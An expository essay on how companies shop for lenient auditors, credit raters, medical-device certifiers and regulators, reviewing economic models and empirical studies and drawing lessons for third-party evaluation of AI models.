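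If the agency's signal is right 90% of the time, bad investments default 20% of the time and its future business is worth $20 million, the expected cost of lying is $3.6 million. The agency would therefore not lie for a $2 million fee. It would do better to lie if refusing meant losing a client worth $10 million over several years.

This temptation exists even with only one agency, because it comes from being paid only for good news. Under conjunctive approval, a developer can't threaten to take its business elsewhere, but an evaluator paid only for approving would still have a reason to approve.

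When there are two agencies, a second good rating is worth less to an issuer than the first, so each agency charges less and gains less by lying, but it also has less future business to lose. In a two-period version of the model, where the penalty for lying is the loss of later fees, these effects cancel out, and two agencies are honest under exactly the same condition as one.

Competition between rating agencies does harm by letting issuers shop for good ratings. If two honest agencies are each right nine times out of ten and err independently, a bad investment gets at least one good rating 19% of the time, compared with 10% for a single agency. The issuer shows only the good rating to "trusting" investors, who take ratings at face value. Bolton and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, one honest agency produces a larger total benefit for investors, issuers and agencies than two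 honest agencies do. But two honest agencies are better than one that inflates its ratings.

The result depends on having enough trusting investors. "Sophisticated" investors understand the conflict of interest and treat a missing rating as bad news, so issuers wouldn't shop if all investors were sophisticated. The result also depends on letting the issuer choose which ratings to publish. If the issuer had to buy both ratings, the agencies would have no reason to lie and investors would benefit from the extra information. The problem is therefore the issuer's power to select an opinion.

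The model probably understates the pressure on AI evaluators in one respect, because it has both agencies see every investment, so an issuer doesn't avoid the stricter one. A developer who needs only one approval can avoid a strict evaluator altogether, which gives that evaluator another reason to relax its standards.

The average standard across a market can also fall without any evaluator lying or lowering its own standard. In the earlier example, Ash, Birch and Cedar wrongly approve 2%, 8% and 20% of the dangerous systems they evaluate. If Cedar attracts 80% of those systems and the others keep 10% each, the share of dangerous systems approved rises from 10% to 17%, because the strict evaluators have lost business to one whose methods happen to be lenient.

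### Choosing a strict approver in order to be believed

A lenient approval is often worth less to the applicant than a strict one, though the argument so far assumes they are worth the same. A restaurant gains little from a rave review by the owner's brother, and a new restaurant that nobody trusts might do better to invite the harshest critic in town.

*A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations* (Lerner and Tirole, 2006) analyzes how the sponsor of a technology chooses a certifier to help persuade users to adopt it. Certifiers differ in how much weight they give to the sponsor's interests and the users'. A tougher certifier is less likely to endorse the technology, but users are more likely to adopt a technology it does endorse.

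Chiao, Lerner and Tirole (2006) set out the model in its simplest form in *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations*. The technology is worth U = a + b + c to users. Everyone knows its apparent attractiveness, a. The certifier discovers its hidden quality, b, which neither the sponsor nor the users know. The sponsor can add concessions, c, such as free licences for its patents. The certifier endorses the technology if U + απ is at least zero, where π is the sponsor's profit and α is the weight the certifier gives it. Users know α and adopt an endorsed technology if they expect U to be at least zero.

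A proposal that looks weaker needs a stricter certifier. Suppose b is equally likely to fall anywhere between −10 and 10, and ignore concessions. If a is −2, users won't adopt the technology without an endorsement, because they expect it to be worth −2. The most lenient certifier they will trust requires a b of at least −6, because the technologies it endorses have an average b of 2, just enough to offset a. The sponsor chooses that certifier and has an 80% chance of an endorsement. If a is −8, users will trust only a certifier that requires a b of at least 6, and the sponsor's chance falls to 20%.

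This is the opposite of what we would expect from the first mechanism, but the choice of certifier still favours the sponsor. In both cases the sponsor picks a certifier just strict enough to be believed, so users gain nothing on average from adopting the technology. A certifier that cared only about users would endorse half as many proposals.

Lerner and Tirole nevertheless found that regulation can't improve on the private choice of certifier for mildly attractive technologies, and that partial regulation makes society worse off when technologies are attractive. Some real organisations also fit the theory. In data on nearly 60 standard-setting bodies, mostly in computing and telecommunications, Chiao and colleagues found that bodies friendlier to sponsors demanded fewer concessions and tended to work in more mature fields. The second finding is weaker evidence, because maturity is only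 a stand-in for how attractive a technology is. The link between friendliness and concessions was looser in fields with fewer competing bodies. When sponsors have few certifiers to choose from, a friendly one may have to demand large concessions, because users would otherwise distrust its endorsement of a weak technology.

*The Optimal Choice of Pre-Launch Reviewer* (Gill and Sgroi, 2011) makes an even stronger case for strict tests. In its model, a firm knows whether its product is good and chooses a public test before launch. The tests are equally expert but differ in toughness, and buyers see both the toughness and the result. The firm then sets its price. It always prefers some test to none, and it always chooses either the toughest or the softest available. The toughest is best for the firm when buyers are doubtful and have little information of their own, and the softest is best when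 they are well informed or already favourable.

For example, suppose half of good products and no bad ones pass the toughest test, while all good products and half of bad ones pass the softest. Buyers pay in proportion to their confidence that the product is good. If they start with 20% confidence, a firm with a good product can expect 56% of the full price by choosing the toughest test and 33% by choosing the softest. If they start with 80% confidence, it can expect 83% from the toughest and 89% from the softest.

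Buyers learn only from the result of a tough test, not from a firm's decision to take it, because a firm with a bad product would also choose the tough test to avoid giving itself away. Gill and Sgroi illustrate the two strategies with Microsoft, which let a friendly blogger preview Windows 7 but gave the PC version of the game *Halo* to GameSpy, a site that had called the original one of the most overrated games ever. The *Halo* example shows that firms sometimes seek out a sceptic, but not how often.

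A failed test in this model lowers the price, whereas a failed approval can prevent release. If failure blocked all sales in the example above, the toughest test would be the better choice only when buyers' initial confidence was below a third, instead of below a half. Bolton and colleagues describe later work by Farhi, Lerner and Tirole in which sellers that can hide their failures from the market may start with the strictest certifier and work their way down.

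### Who needs to be convinced

In these models, the applicant has to convince an audience that can refuse. In *Certifying New Technologies*, Farhi, Lerner and Tirole (2005) found that a standard-setting body in the static version of their model certifies effectively if and only if it gives enough weight to users' interests. Users who know that a body neglects them can ignore its endorsement.

The law may leave the developer with no such audience. If any one approval makes a release lawful, a lenient evaluator's certificate is as good as a strict one's. In the numerical version of Lerner and Tirole's model, a sponsor who no longer had to persuade users would choose a certifier that endorsed everything. Bolton and colleagues point out that rules allowing fund managers to buy only well-rated investments can make those managers trust ratings more. A regulator that must accept any licensed evaluator's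 certificate is in much the same position, even if its staff know which evaluators are lenient.

Customers, insurers or investors could still insist on a strict certificate, which would give developers a reason to seek one even where the law doesn't require it. They are more likely to do so for risks they bear themselves. A company buying a model to prepare its accounts wants to know whether the model makes accounting mistakes, but it has less reason to pay extra for assurance that the model won't help a stranger make a pathogen.

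### Reputation

A certifier sells its credibility, so it has a strong reason to protect its standards. A rating agency or auditor that sells one false approval risks all its later business. Bolton and colleagues cite the downfall of the audit firm Arthur Andersen as an example of how severe the punishment can be. Competition can strengthen this incentive, because clients and investors can more easily abandon a discredited certifier when they have an alternative. But competition can also weaken the incentive, because a certifier with a smaller market share has less future business to protect.

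*The Credit Ratings Game* gives a rough idea of how much an agency's reputation must be worth to keep it honest. The agency's future business must be worth more than the fee divided by e × p, the probability that a lie leads to a default. With the earlier figures of 90% and 20%, that is 5.6 times the fee. If a dangerous product caused visible harm only 1% of the time, the future business would have to be worth 111 times the fee. Even this is optimistic, because the model assumes that investors can always tell after a default whether the agency lied, which Bolton and colleagues call somewhat extreme.

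Reputation is also weaker during a boom, because more investors take ratings at face value and fewer bad investments default. Bolton and colleagues summarise related work by Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet, in which an agency can build a reputation by being accurate and then exploit it by selling inflated ratings.

The fear of being caught lying also cannot prevent shopping in which nobody lies. An evaluator that honestly passes a system after four others have refused it may not know about the refusals. If the system later causes harm, the evaluator can show from its records that it followed its usual method.

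The reputation argument is therefore most convincing for frequent harms that people can easily trace to the product. Customers would probably notice within one filing season that an evaluator had approved bad tax software. An evaluator that approved a model that could help make a pathogen could keep its good reputation for years if nobody tried to use the model that way.

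## What happened where companies could choose their auditor, rater or certifier?

In most countries, a listed company chooses and pays the auditor who checks its accounts, and one auditor's opinion is enough. (Some countries require joint audits by two firms, which a later section discusses.) An auditor who doubts that a company will survive the coming year has to say so in a going-concern opinion. This warning makes it harder to raise money, so a company in trouble has a reason to look for an auditor who won't issue one. Auditors' opinions are public, and researchers have spent more than forty years searching them for signs that companies shop for favorable ones.

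### The opinion a company didn't get

The simplest test is to check whether companies that changed auditors got better opinions. Chow and Rice (1982) did this in *Qualified Audit Opinions and Auditor Switching*, as did later studies. According to Newton, Persellin and colleagues (2016), in *Internal Control Opinion Shopping and Audit Market Competition*, these studies found that companies that switched after a going-concern opinion were not significantly more likely to get a clean opinion from the new auditor. Several researchers concluded that opinion shopping was futile.

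Changing auditors can spare companies a warning even when the new auditors give as many warnings as the old ones did, because companies often switch while their finances are getting worse. Suppose 100 companies change auditors. The old auditors gave 30 of them a warning in their final year, and the new auditors give 30 a warning in their first. If the old auditors would have given 45 warnings in that second year, the switch spared 15 companies a warning.

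The comparison also leaves out every company that kept its auditor, and so misses any that shopped by staying.

Lennox (2000), in *Do companies successfully engage in opinion-shopping?*, dealt with both problems by estimating the opinion that each UK company would have received if it had made the opposite decision. The method has two steps. The first is a regression that predicts unfavourable opinions from last year's opinion, the company's finances and whether it has just changed auditors. The regression allows a factor such as heavy debt to count for more with a new auditor than with an established one, or for less. It can therefore make two predictions for the same company:

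gap = P(unfavourable opinion if it stays) − P(unfavourable opinion if it switches).

The second step tests whether this gap helps predict which companies dismiss their auditors. For example, a company might have a 60% chance of a warning if it stays with its auditor and a 45% chance if it switches, a gap of 15 percentage points. If companies with large positive gaps tend to switch and those with negative gaps tend to stay, they are behaving as shoppers would.

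The UK companies did behave this way. They would have received unfavourable opinions more often if they had made the opposite decisions about switching. When Lennox left out the companies that kept their auditors, as the American studies had done, the evidence of shopping disappeared.

In *Opinion Shopping and Audit Committees*, Lennox (2002) applied the same method to American companies, using 18,445 decisions to keep an auditor and 828 dismissals between 1996 and 1998. Contrary to the American studies, he found shopping in the United States as well, even though companies there must promptly disclose a change of auditor and any recent disagreement with the old one. He estimated that shopping motivated 17% of the dismissals, or about 140.

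Lennox also found that audit committees, the board members who oversee the accounts, were more likely to disapprove of the dismissals that his model classified as shopping. Independent members were then more likely to leave the committees that had disapproved. These findings make it less likely that the model's results were a statistical accident, although Lennox had to infer some of the disapproval from how often committees met.

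The method can't measure motives, however. A company that has just hired a better finance director might change auditors in the same year and also deserve a better opinion. If the regression doesn't account for the new director, the better opinion could look like the result of shopping.

A new auditor can also give a better opinion without being more lenient. In *Bankruptcy, Auditor Switching and Audit Failure*, Lennox (1998) used UK data from 1987 to 1994 and found that managers switched auditors to avoid unfavourable reports, but also that new auditors were less accurate because they knew less about the company. He concluded that switching wasn't necessarily against investors' interests, and that forcing companies to change auditors regularly could make reports less accurate.

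### Where auditors compete

Newton and colleagues applied Lennox's approach to auditors' opinions on internal controls, the procedures that should keep errors and fraud out of the accounts. Auditors of many American listed companies have also had to give these opinions since 2004. If an auditor finds a defect and there is a reasonable possibility that it would let a material error through, the defect is a "material weakness" and the auditor must publish an adverse opinion. If the defect is less serious, the auditor tells only the managers and the audit committee. Honest auditors can disagree about how serious a defect is, so a company may be able to avoid an adverse opinion by choosing a more lenient auditor.

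The study covered 11,361 company-years from 2005 to 2011, all starting with one of the four largest audit firms as auditor. Companies dismissed the auditor in only 322 of them. Again, companies tended to stay or switch depending on which choice had the lower predicted risk of an adverse opinion.

Newton and colleagues also tested whether this depended on local competition, which they measured in three ways. One was the gap between the share of audit fees held by the company's own auditor and that of its nearest rival in the same metropolitan area. In their main test, they found shopping in the more competitive half of the markets and none in the other half, whichever measure they used. In an alternative test, they found it in both halves, so there is better support for the conclusion that competition made shopping more common than for the claim that shopping required competition.

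Most of the evidence came from companies that could move to a smaller audit firm, and it was weaker when the researchers counted only moves among the four largest firms. The 85 dismissals in the second half of the financial year fitted the shopping pattern in every version of the test, while the 237 earlier dismissals fitted it in only some. Companies may wait until they can guess what the auditor will conclude, which would explain the difference.

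A late switch doesn't prove that a company escaped scrutiny, though. *Determinants and consequences of auditor switching during fiscal year‐end audit fieldwork* (2023) reports that companies that switched auditors during the year-end audit were more likely than other switchers to receive a going-concern opinion and to correct their accounts in the new auditor's first year. Some of them may have been in so much trouble that any auditor would have noticed.

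Newton and colleagues found no shopping for going-concern opinions in the same period, but found it in data from before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the 2002 law that tightened American audit rules. Reported material weaknesses fell from 629 in the first year of the new opinions to 141 in 2011, and regulators worried that auditors had become less rigorous. Newton and colleagues found that shopping was no stronger in the later years than in the earlier ones, so it can't explain the fall.

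It is less certain that competition lowers audit quality in general. *The existence and effect of competition in the audit market* describes the research as conflicting, with several studies linking more concentrated markets to higher fees and poorer audits.

### What happened to the accounts

Shopping for an auditor matters most if it leads to worse accounts. The American Accounting Association summarises a study by Choi, Chung, Sonu and Zang of about 3,560 American companies that were losing money or running short of cash. The researchers used a model to predict whether keeping its auditor or switching would help each company avoid a going-concern opinion, which warns that a company may not survive. They classed the 57% of companies that made the helpful choice as shoppers. Only 16% of shoppers received the warning, compared with 28% of the others. Among 142 companies that went bankrupt,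 45% of the shoppers had clean opinions beforehand, compared with 19% of the others.

A company that never thought about its next audit opinion would often make the favourable choice by chance, and most companies keep their auditors anyway, so the 57% doesn't measure how many companies set out to deceive anyone. The more telling result is that misstatements were more common only among shoppers that changed auditors. Those that kept their auditors were no more likely to correct their accounts later than companies that hadn't shopped.

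These results seem to contradict those of Newton and colleagues, who found no shopping for going-concern opinions after 2002, but the samples were very different. Fewer than 1% of the companies in Newton's sample received a going-concern opinion, so the test had little to detect. Choi and colleagues looked only at companies in difficulty. They found that shopping fell sharply from 2004 to 2006 and then returned to its old level, which suggests that stricter supervision of auditors had only a temporary effect.

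In the ECGI article quoted earlier to define opinion shopping, DeFond, Zhang and Zhao studied the changes in accounting estimates that new auditors allowed, rather than the opinions they wrote. A company might decide, for instance, that its delivery vans will last ten years instead of five, which spreads their cost over more years and raises this year's profit. The study covered 1,809 auditor switches between 2004 and 2015. Profit-raising changes that managers chose to make appeared in 2.0% of company-years before a switch and about 4.5% afterwards. Changes forced by outside events, such as the settlement of a lawsuit, didn't increase significantly.

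If the new auditors had simply been reviewing everything afresh, both kinds of change would probably have increased. Companies that made the changes that raised profits after switching were also more likely to have to correct their profits downwards later, and their shares did worse. DeFond and colleagues could not tell whether the new auditors knew that the estimates were doubtful or lacked the experience to notice. In either case, the new auditor was a weaker check than the old one.

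Not every favourable switch does harm. Smith School of Business' *Shopping for a Pretty Picture or An Accurate One?* describes research on companies that moved between offices of the same audit firm and received better going-concern opinions. The researchers attributed the improvement mainly to larger offices with more relevant expertise, which an honest company would want from a second opinion.

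Evidence from other countries is mixed. *Opinion-shopping* (Garcia Osma, Gill-de-Albornoz Noguer and colleagues, 2022) used a long series of Spanish data and found that companies successfully shopped for audit opinions by changing audit firms, but not by changing the partner in charge of the audit. An earlier study by Chen and colleagues found successful shopping among partners in China.

South Korea restricted companies' choice of auditor. From 2000, companies on its main exchange had to keep an auditor for three years, and from 2006 they had to change after six. *To Hide Behind the Mask of Mandates* (2025) uses Lennox's method to estimate what companies would have preferred without these rules. Companies required to keep an auditor they would have kept anyway were more likely to get a clean opinion and had more irregularities in their accounts, but those required to change when they would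 have changed anyway gained nothing. Companies that had benefited were also more likely to rehire the same auditor once they were free to choose, so an auditor may be lenient to a client that can't leave this year in the hope of keeping it later. However, the article also cites work by Lee and colleagues that compared the rules as a whole and found the opposite pattern, with less opinion shopping under compulsory retention and more under compulsory rotation.

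The auditing studies give good evidence that some companies select lenient auditors, and weaker evidence that competition lowers standards across the profession. AI evaluation most resembles auditing where an auditor has to judge severity. An evaluator who finds that a model gives some help with designing a pathogen must decide whether the help is serious enough to report as a failure, and another evaluator could reasonably disagree. A replacement evaluator would also start out knowing less about the developer's systems. But researchers could study auditors only because the law requires companies to publish every audit opinion and announce every change of auditor. Without similar duties for AI developers, nobody could repeat Lennox's test on them.

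### Credit ratings before 2008

A company that issues bonds chooses and pays the agencies that rate them. Before the financial crisis, banks used ratings to sell investments made from mortgages and other loans. They pooled the loans and divided the pool into tranches, so that losses fell on the lowest tranche first and reached the top one last. The top tranches usually received the highest rating, AAA.

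Banks could choose which ratings to buy and publish, as in the models of ratings shopping described earlier. If a bank publishes only one agency's rating because the others would have been lower, investments with a single rating should do worse than those with two or three.

Benmelech and Dlugosz (2009), in *The Credit Rating Crisis*, found that by early 2008 the agencies had downgraded tranches with a single rating more often than others, especially if the rating came from Standard & Poor's, and more severely. This fits the explanation that banks shopped for favorable ratings, but nobody could see the ratings that the banks had turned down. A bank might also have bought only one rating because the deal was too small or unusual to justify a second fee.

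Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013), in *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, found the reverse for collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), a particularly troubled part of the market. CDOs are pools of bonds, loans or tranches from other pools. Investors paid more for AAA tranches rated by both Moody's and Standard & Poor's than for those rated by only one, yet the tranches with two ratings defaulted more often. If banks had only been picking the more generous of two independent opinions, a second AAA rating should have been a sign of safety.

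Griffin and colleagues prefer to explain this by catering, in which an agency loosens its own judgment to match a competitor. When one agency's assumptions about a CDO were stricter than its rival's, it tended to raise its rating above what its own model supported, so the bank didn't have to drop the stricter agency. These adjustments also helped to predict later downgrades.

Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, examined 916 CDOs and found that one of the top agencies often made such adjustments, approving larger AAA tranches than its main model justified. Before April 2007, 91.2% of the AAA-rated CDOs met only the agency's own default standard for AA, the next grade down. Once this lower standard and the adjustments are accounted for, the average AAA tranche had only as much protection against losses as the agency would normally require for BBB,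 eight steps lower.

A second approval gave investors little protection because the two agencies' errors were correlated. Competition was one cause. Another was probably that both agencies relied on similar histories of house prices, which contained no nationwide collapse like the one that followed.

Ordinary corporate bonds allow a separate test of competition, since they are much simpler and large issuers normally had ratings from both Moody's and Standard & Poor's. In *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, Becker and Milbourn (2011) used the growth of a third agency, Fitch, which gained more business in some industries than in others. As Fitch's share of an industry rose, the two older agencies gave higher ratings there. Their ratings also became less closely related to the interest rates investors demanded, and worse at predicting defaults. This loss of accuracy suggests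 that the agencies did not raise their ratings because companies had become safer.

But Fitch didn't enter industries at random. Bae, Kang and Wang argued in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015) that unmeasured differences between industries explained the higher ratings. Once they controlled for these differences, they found no relation between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings. Their finding casts doubt on the case for a general race to the bottom in corporate ratings.

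The evidence that raters lowered their standards is strongest for CDOs, where the products were complicated, the clients were few and large, and the raters could depart from their own models without investors noticing. The evidence that banks selected the more lenient rater is mixed. AI evaluators also assess complicated products for few clients, and they must use judgment to turn test results into a verdict. But inflated ratings became obvious within a few years because borrowers stopped paying. The mistaken approval of a dangerous model could go unnoticed for much longer.

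### Medical devices in the European Union

A manufacturer needs a certificate from a notified body to sell a hip or breast implant in the European Union. The manufacturer can apply to any body designated for that type of device, in any member state, and the certificate is valid throughout the Union. Surgeons in every member state can therefore implant a device that only the most lenient body would approve.

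In 2012, journalists from the *BMJ*, a British medical journal, and the *Daily Telegraph* tested how easy it was to find a lenient notified body. They invented a manufacturer and a metal-on-metal hip implant, and approached notified bodies as if they wanted to sell it. Cohen (2012) described the results in *How a Fake Hip Showed Up Failings in European Device Regulation*. The paperwork for the invented hip resembled that of a real implant that its maker had recalled in 2010 because too many patients needed it replaced. A notified body in Slovakia nevertheless indicated it was prepared to certify the design.

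The journalists went looking for weak certifiers, so their investigation can't show what share of notified bodies would have done the same. It does show that a manufacturer with a dangerous design could have found a weak certifier. How many real manufacturers did so is unknown.

The breast-implant scandal of the same period was mainly a case of fraud and weak inspection, though it is sometimes treated as another example of shopping. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical material, and hundreds of thousands of women received them. Its notified body was TÜV Rheinland, a large and well-known German organisation, which visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, announced every visit in advance, and never had the implants tested. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010.

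In 2017, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the law at the time did not require notified bodies to make surprise visits or test devices unless they had evidence that something was wrong. A second notified body following the same minimum procedures would probably have missed the silicone too, so for this kind of failure, better inspection matters more than the number of approvals.

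The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 addressed both problems. Notified bodies had to apply for designation again under stricter requirements, and experts from the European Commission and other member states joined the national authority in assessing them. Notified bodies must now make an unannounced visit to each manufacturer at least once every five years and test samples of certain devices. For some high-risk implants, an independent expert panel can review the notified body's assessment of the clinical evidence. The panel has no veto, but the notified body must justify any departure from its opinion.

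The regulation also makes it harder to hide failed attempts. A manufacturer may not apply to two notified bodies at once for the same assessment. When it applies to a new one, it must declare any earlier refusal and any application it withdrew before a decision. If withdrawals did not have to be declared, a manufacturer that expected a refusal could withdraw and apply to another body without revealing the first attempt.

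Under the stricter checks, too few notified bodies had the capacity to recertify existing devices on time. In 2023 the EU extended the deadlines for many of these devices to the end of 2027 or 2028, partly to avoid shortages.

Of the three fields, medical devices most clearly gave companies the opportunity to shop for a lenient certifier, though there is the least evidence of how often they did so. Medical devices are also the closest legal precedent for AI, since the EU's AI Act gives notified bodies a role in certifying some systems. Rules like those of 2017 on refusals and withdrawals would stop an AI developer from hiding earlier applications from a new evaluator, but would not stop it from going to the most lenient evaluator first.

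## When does choice among jurisdictions lower standards?

In 2023, a crypto exchange that wanted customers in both France and Malta had to satisfy both countries' regulators. The European Union's Markets in Crypto-Assets regulation (MiCA) has since made a licence from any member state valid in all of them, so the exchange now needs only one regulator's approval and can apply in whichever country it prefers.

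This difference largely decides whether companies can escape strict rules by choosing their jurisdiction. Under mutual recognition, or a home-state licence that other states must honour, a company needs only one approval and can seek it from the most lenient regulator. Where each regulator controls access to its own market, a company can avoid a strict regulator only by giving up the customers in that market, and it needs every approval to sell everywhere. Even then, each regulator has less power than under true conjunctive approval, because a refusal closes only one market. That could still make a product not worth building if the market is as large as the United States, but probably not if it is as small as Iceland.

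### The argument over Delaware

An American company can incorporate in any state, wherever its offices are, and courts apply that state's law to disputes between its shareholders and managers. Most of the largest companies have chosen Delaware, which earns a large share of its revenue from incorporation taxes and fees.

William Cary, a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, called states' competition for incorporations a race for the bottom in *Federalism and Corporate Law* (1974). Managers usually decide where to incorporate, and Cary argued that Delaware had attracted them by weakening their duties to shareholders. He wanted federal minimum standards.

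Ralph Winter replied in *State Law, Shareholder Protection, and the Theory of the Corporation* (1977) that investors would notice. Suppose Delaware let managers keep 5% of profits that should go to shareholders. Investors would pay less for shares in Delaware companies, which would then have more trouble raising money and be easier to take over. To avoid this, managers would choose a state whose law investors trusted. Roberta Romano added in *Law as a Product* (1985) that companies have a reason to trust Delaware because it depends on incorporation fees, which it could lose if its law deteriorated.

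Share prices support each side on a different point. In *Do Regulators Search for the Quiet Life?*, Rosen (2001) summarises studies by Romano and others in which share prices stayed about the same or rose slightly when companies moved their incorporation to another state. That is hard to explain if companies moved to exploit shareholders. But share prices fell when states passed laws that protected managers' jobs by helping companies resist hostile takeovers. Rosen concludes that states seem to serve whoever decides where to incorporate, which is good for shareholders when managers want the same things as they do.

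A recent episode looks more like Cary's account. In January 2024, a Delaware judge cancelled Elon Musk's Tesla pay package, worth about $56 billion. Tesla moved its incorporation to Texas that June, and other companies considered leaving. In March 2025, Delaware's legislature made it harder for shareholders to challenge deals with a controlling shareholder. Supporters argued that the courts had become too strict, and they may have been right, but the legislature acted because it feared losing companies.

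Winter's argument doesn't extend to a company's neighbours, who don't set its share price. The economist Charles Tiebout's model of competition between local governments, which many defenders of regulatory competition rely on, has the same limit. It predicts good standards if moving is free and each place bears all the effects of its own policy. Rosen mentions a case where the second condition failed. Britain left sulphur emissions from its power stations uncontrolled for many years because the wind carried most of the damage to continental Europe. A country that hosted the developer of a dangerous AI model could be in a similar position, since it would get the jobs and taxes while most of the potential victims lived abroad.

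### When a strict market sets the standard

Competition between jurisdictions can also raise standards. In *Trading Up* (1995), the political scientist David Vogel called this the California effect, after the state's rules on car emissions. Federal law let California set stricter limits than the rest of the country and later let other states copy them. California was too big a market for carmakers to give up, so they developed cleaner cars. They then had less reason to resist the same limits elsewhere, and in 1990 Congress raised national standards to about California's level.

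Anu Bradford described a similar effect of European rules in a 2012 article and then a book, *The Brussels Effect* (2020). She lists five conditions under which one jurisdiction can set a standard for the world without anyone else's agreement:

- its market is too large for companies to give up
- its officials have the expertise and powers to enforce the rules
- it wants stricter rules than other places do
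- the rules cover something that can't easily move away, such as sales to consumers
- companies find it impractical or too expensive to make a different version for other markets.

The last condition explains why some strict rules spread and others stay where they are. Let V be the profit a company makes in the strict market, C the cost of complying there, G the extra cost of selling the compliant version everywhere else, and S the extra cost of keeping two versions. The company stays in the strict market if

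V > C + min(G, S),

and it uses the strict version worldwide if G is also smaller than S. Suppose V is $100 million, C is $30 million, G is $20 million and S is $25 million. Selling one strict version everywhere costs $50 million and keeping two versions costs $55 million, so the strict standard spreads. If S falls to $5 million, the company complies only where it has to. And if the strict market were worth just $30 million, the company would leave it.

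Apple has applied one EU rule worldwide but not another. After the EU required a common charging port, Apple put that port on iPhones everywhere, because making two kinds of phone would have been wasteful. When the EU required Apple to allow rival app stores, Apple allowed them in the EU but kept them out of the United States, since software can check where a user is.

Some AI rules spread to other jurisdictions more easily than others. A developer that tests whether a model can help with biological weapons before selling it in Europe has tested the same model that it sells in Brazil, so a testing rule should spread easily. This requires that the developer want access to the strict market enough to comply. If a rule restricts what a chatbot may do with users' personal data, the developer can limit its compliance to the jurisdiction that set the rule.

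The California effect also depends on whether a higher authority lets the strict jurisdiction keep its standards. In 2025, Congress and President Trump revoked the federal permission for California's newest emissions limits on cars and lorries, and California sued to keep them.

### American banks and their examiners

American banking allows closer tests of whether regulators differ and whether banks take advantage of the differences. A commercial bank chooses between a national charter, which puts it under the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), and a state charter. A state bank answers to both its state's regulator and a federal one, which is the Federal Reserve if the bank joins the Federal Reserve System and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) otherwise.

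Regulators can lose a lot of money when a bank switches regulators. *Switching primary federal regulators* (Rosen, 2005) reports that the OCC lost fees worth 2% of its budget when Chase Manhattan chose a state charter after a merger in 1995. When Chase's successor returned to a national charter after another merger in 2004, New York's banking department lost 27% of its revenue.

Careful banks and reckless ones may choose different regulators, so comparing the ratings that regulators give their own banks wouldn't show which regulator is stricter. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) avoids this problem by comparing the ratings that federal and state examiners give the same bank. Since the mid-1990s, these examiners have taken turns inspecting many state-chartered banks, usually every 12 or 18 months. The schedule doesn't depend on how the bank is doing, so if one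 examiner regularly gives the same bank worse ratings than the other, the difference comes from the examiner.

Federal and state examiners use the same rules to rate banks from 1 (sound) to 5 (in serious trouble). Between 1996 and 2010, federal examiners made 62% of the downgrades and 69% of the downgrades to a rating of 3 or worse. State examiners made more of the upgrades, partly reversing the federal downgrades. The gap was widest in the ratings for management, where examiners have the most discretion. The measured gap may understate the real one, because some banks tidied their accounts before a federal inspection.

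During the federal turns, banks held more capital and reported more overdue loans and lower profits, but their lending grew at the same rate. States whose examiners were especially lenient compared with federal ones also had more bank failures, and the FDIC recovered less from the assets of their failed banks. These links are weaker evidence than the rotation itself, because a poor local economy could both cause banks to fail and make examiners more lenient. Agarwal and colleagues found that local unemployment was the most important of the explanations they tested for state leniency. Short-staffed state agencies also tended to be more lenient. The study found no sign that examiners were lenient in the hope of getting a job at a bank.

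The rotation gave banks no choice of examiner, so it can't show how often they shop for one. But in a wider look at banks, Agarwal and colleagues found that the gap between federal and state examiners was related to where banks chose to enter or relocate. They also found that the rotation reduced paperwork and made supervision significantly more lenient than under the earlier system, in which federal and state examiners both inspected a bank every period. That comparison is probably the closest in banking to replacing two required approvals with one, although most of the banks were small and all had good ratings when they entered the rotation.

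### Do banks gain by switching?

A bank might also switch to escape an unreasonable regulator. Rosen (2003), in *Is Three a Crowd?*, found evidence that some examiners wanted a "quiet life" and made things difficult for banks whose changes would have meant more work for the examiners. He also found that regulators seemed to specialise, so a bank with a new strategy could find one that suited it.

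Rosen's 2005 article examined 2,298 switches between regulators from 1977 to 2003, made by about one in ten banks. In a race to the bottom, banks that switched should have taken more risk without earning more, because their new regulators let them gamble with insured deposits. If competition was useful, they should have earned more without becoming more likely to fail. Rosen left out switches that followed a merger, since merging banks with different regulators have to pick one. Before 1992, switching made little difference. From 1992 to 2003, banks that switched earned higher returns, and although they held somewhat less equity, their risk of failure didn't rise.

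However, the sample covers good years for banking and ends before the crisis that would have tested the finding. A bank that quietly takes bigger risks can look well run until a recession.

A later study, Rezende's *The Effects of Bank Charter Switching on Supervisory Ratings* (2014), found less favourable results. It used the fees that regulators charge to separate the effect of switching from other reasons a bank's rating might improve. Banks received better ratings after switching to either a national or a state charter, and they failed more often than other banks with the same rating.

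These findings can be consistent. A bank that switches may be no riskier than it was before, as Rosen found, but have a better rating than it deserves. The switch would then do harm by misleading people who rely on the rating, including the regulators who use it to set the bank's deposit insurance premiums. Rosen's measures may also have missed some of the risk.

Small banks have also switched regulators for more ordinary reasons. The Richmond Fed's *Shopping for Bank Regulators* reports that most charter changes after the financial crisis were by small community banks moving from national to state charters. The law professor Arthur Wilmarth explained there that a state regulator was more likely than a national one to answer a small bank's phone call.

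### Countrywide changes regulator

Countrywide was one of the largest mortgage lenders in the United States before the 2008 crisis. Many of its loans were "option ARMs", which let borrowers pay so little each month that their debt could grow. In December 2006, Countrywide applied to switch regulators from the OCC and the Federal Reserve to the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), which oversaw savings banks and had been trying to attract new members. According to American Banker's *Countrywide to Drop Bank Charter in Favor of OTS*, the plan would move $88.9 billion of assets to the new charter.

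Countrywide said publicly that it wanted a single regulator that specialised in housing, but the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission later obtained internal papers showing other reasons. One briefing described OTS regulation of holding companies as "not as intrusive as that of the Federal Reserve" and the OTS itself as less sophisticated. The chief executive, Angelo Mozilo, told colleagues that option ARMs troubled the Fed but not the OTS. The OCC's top examiner at Countrywide told the commission that Mozilo had also feared the OCC's position on property appraisals would be "killing the business".

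Countrywide's bank did not have to relocate to change regulators. The Office of Thrift Supervision announced on 5 March in *OTS Approves Countrywide Application* (2007) that the bank would carry on its existing business from its existing buildings.

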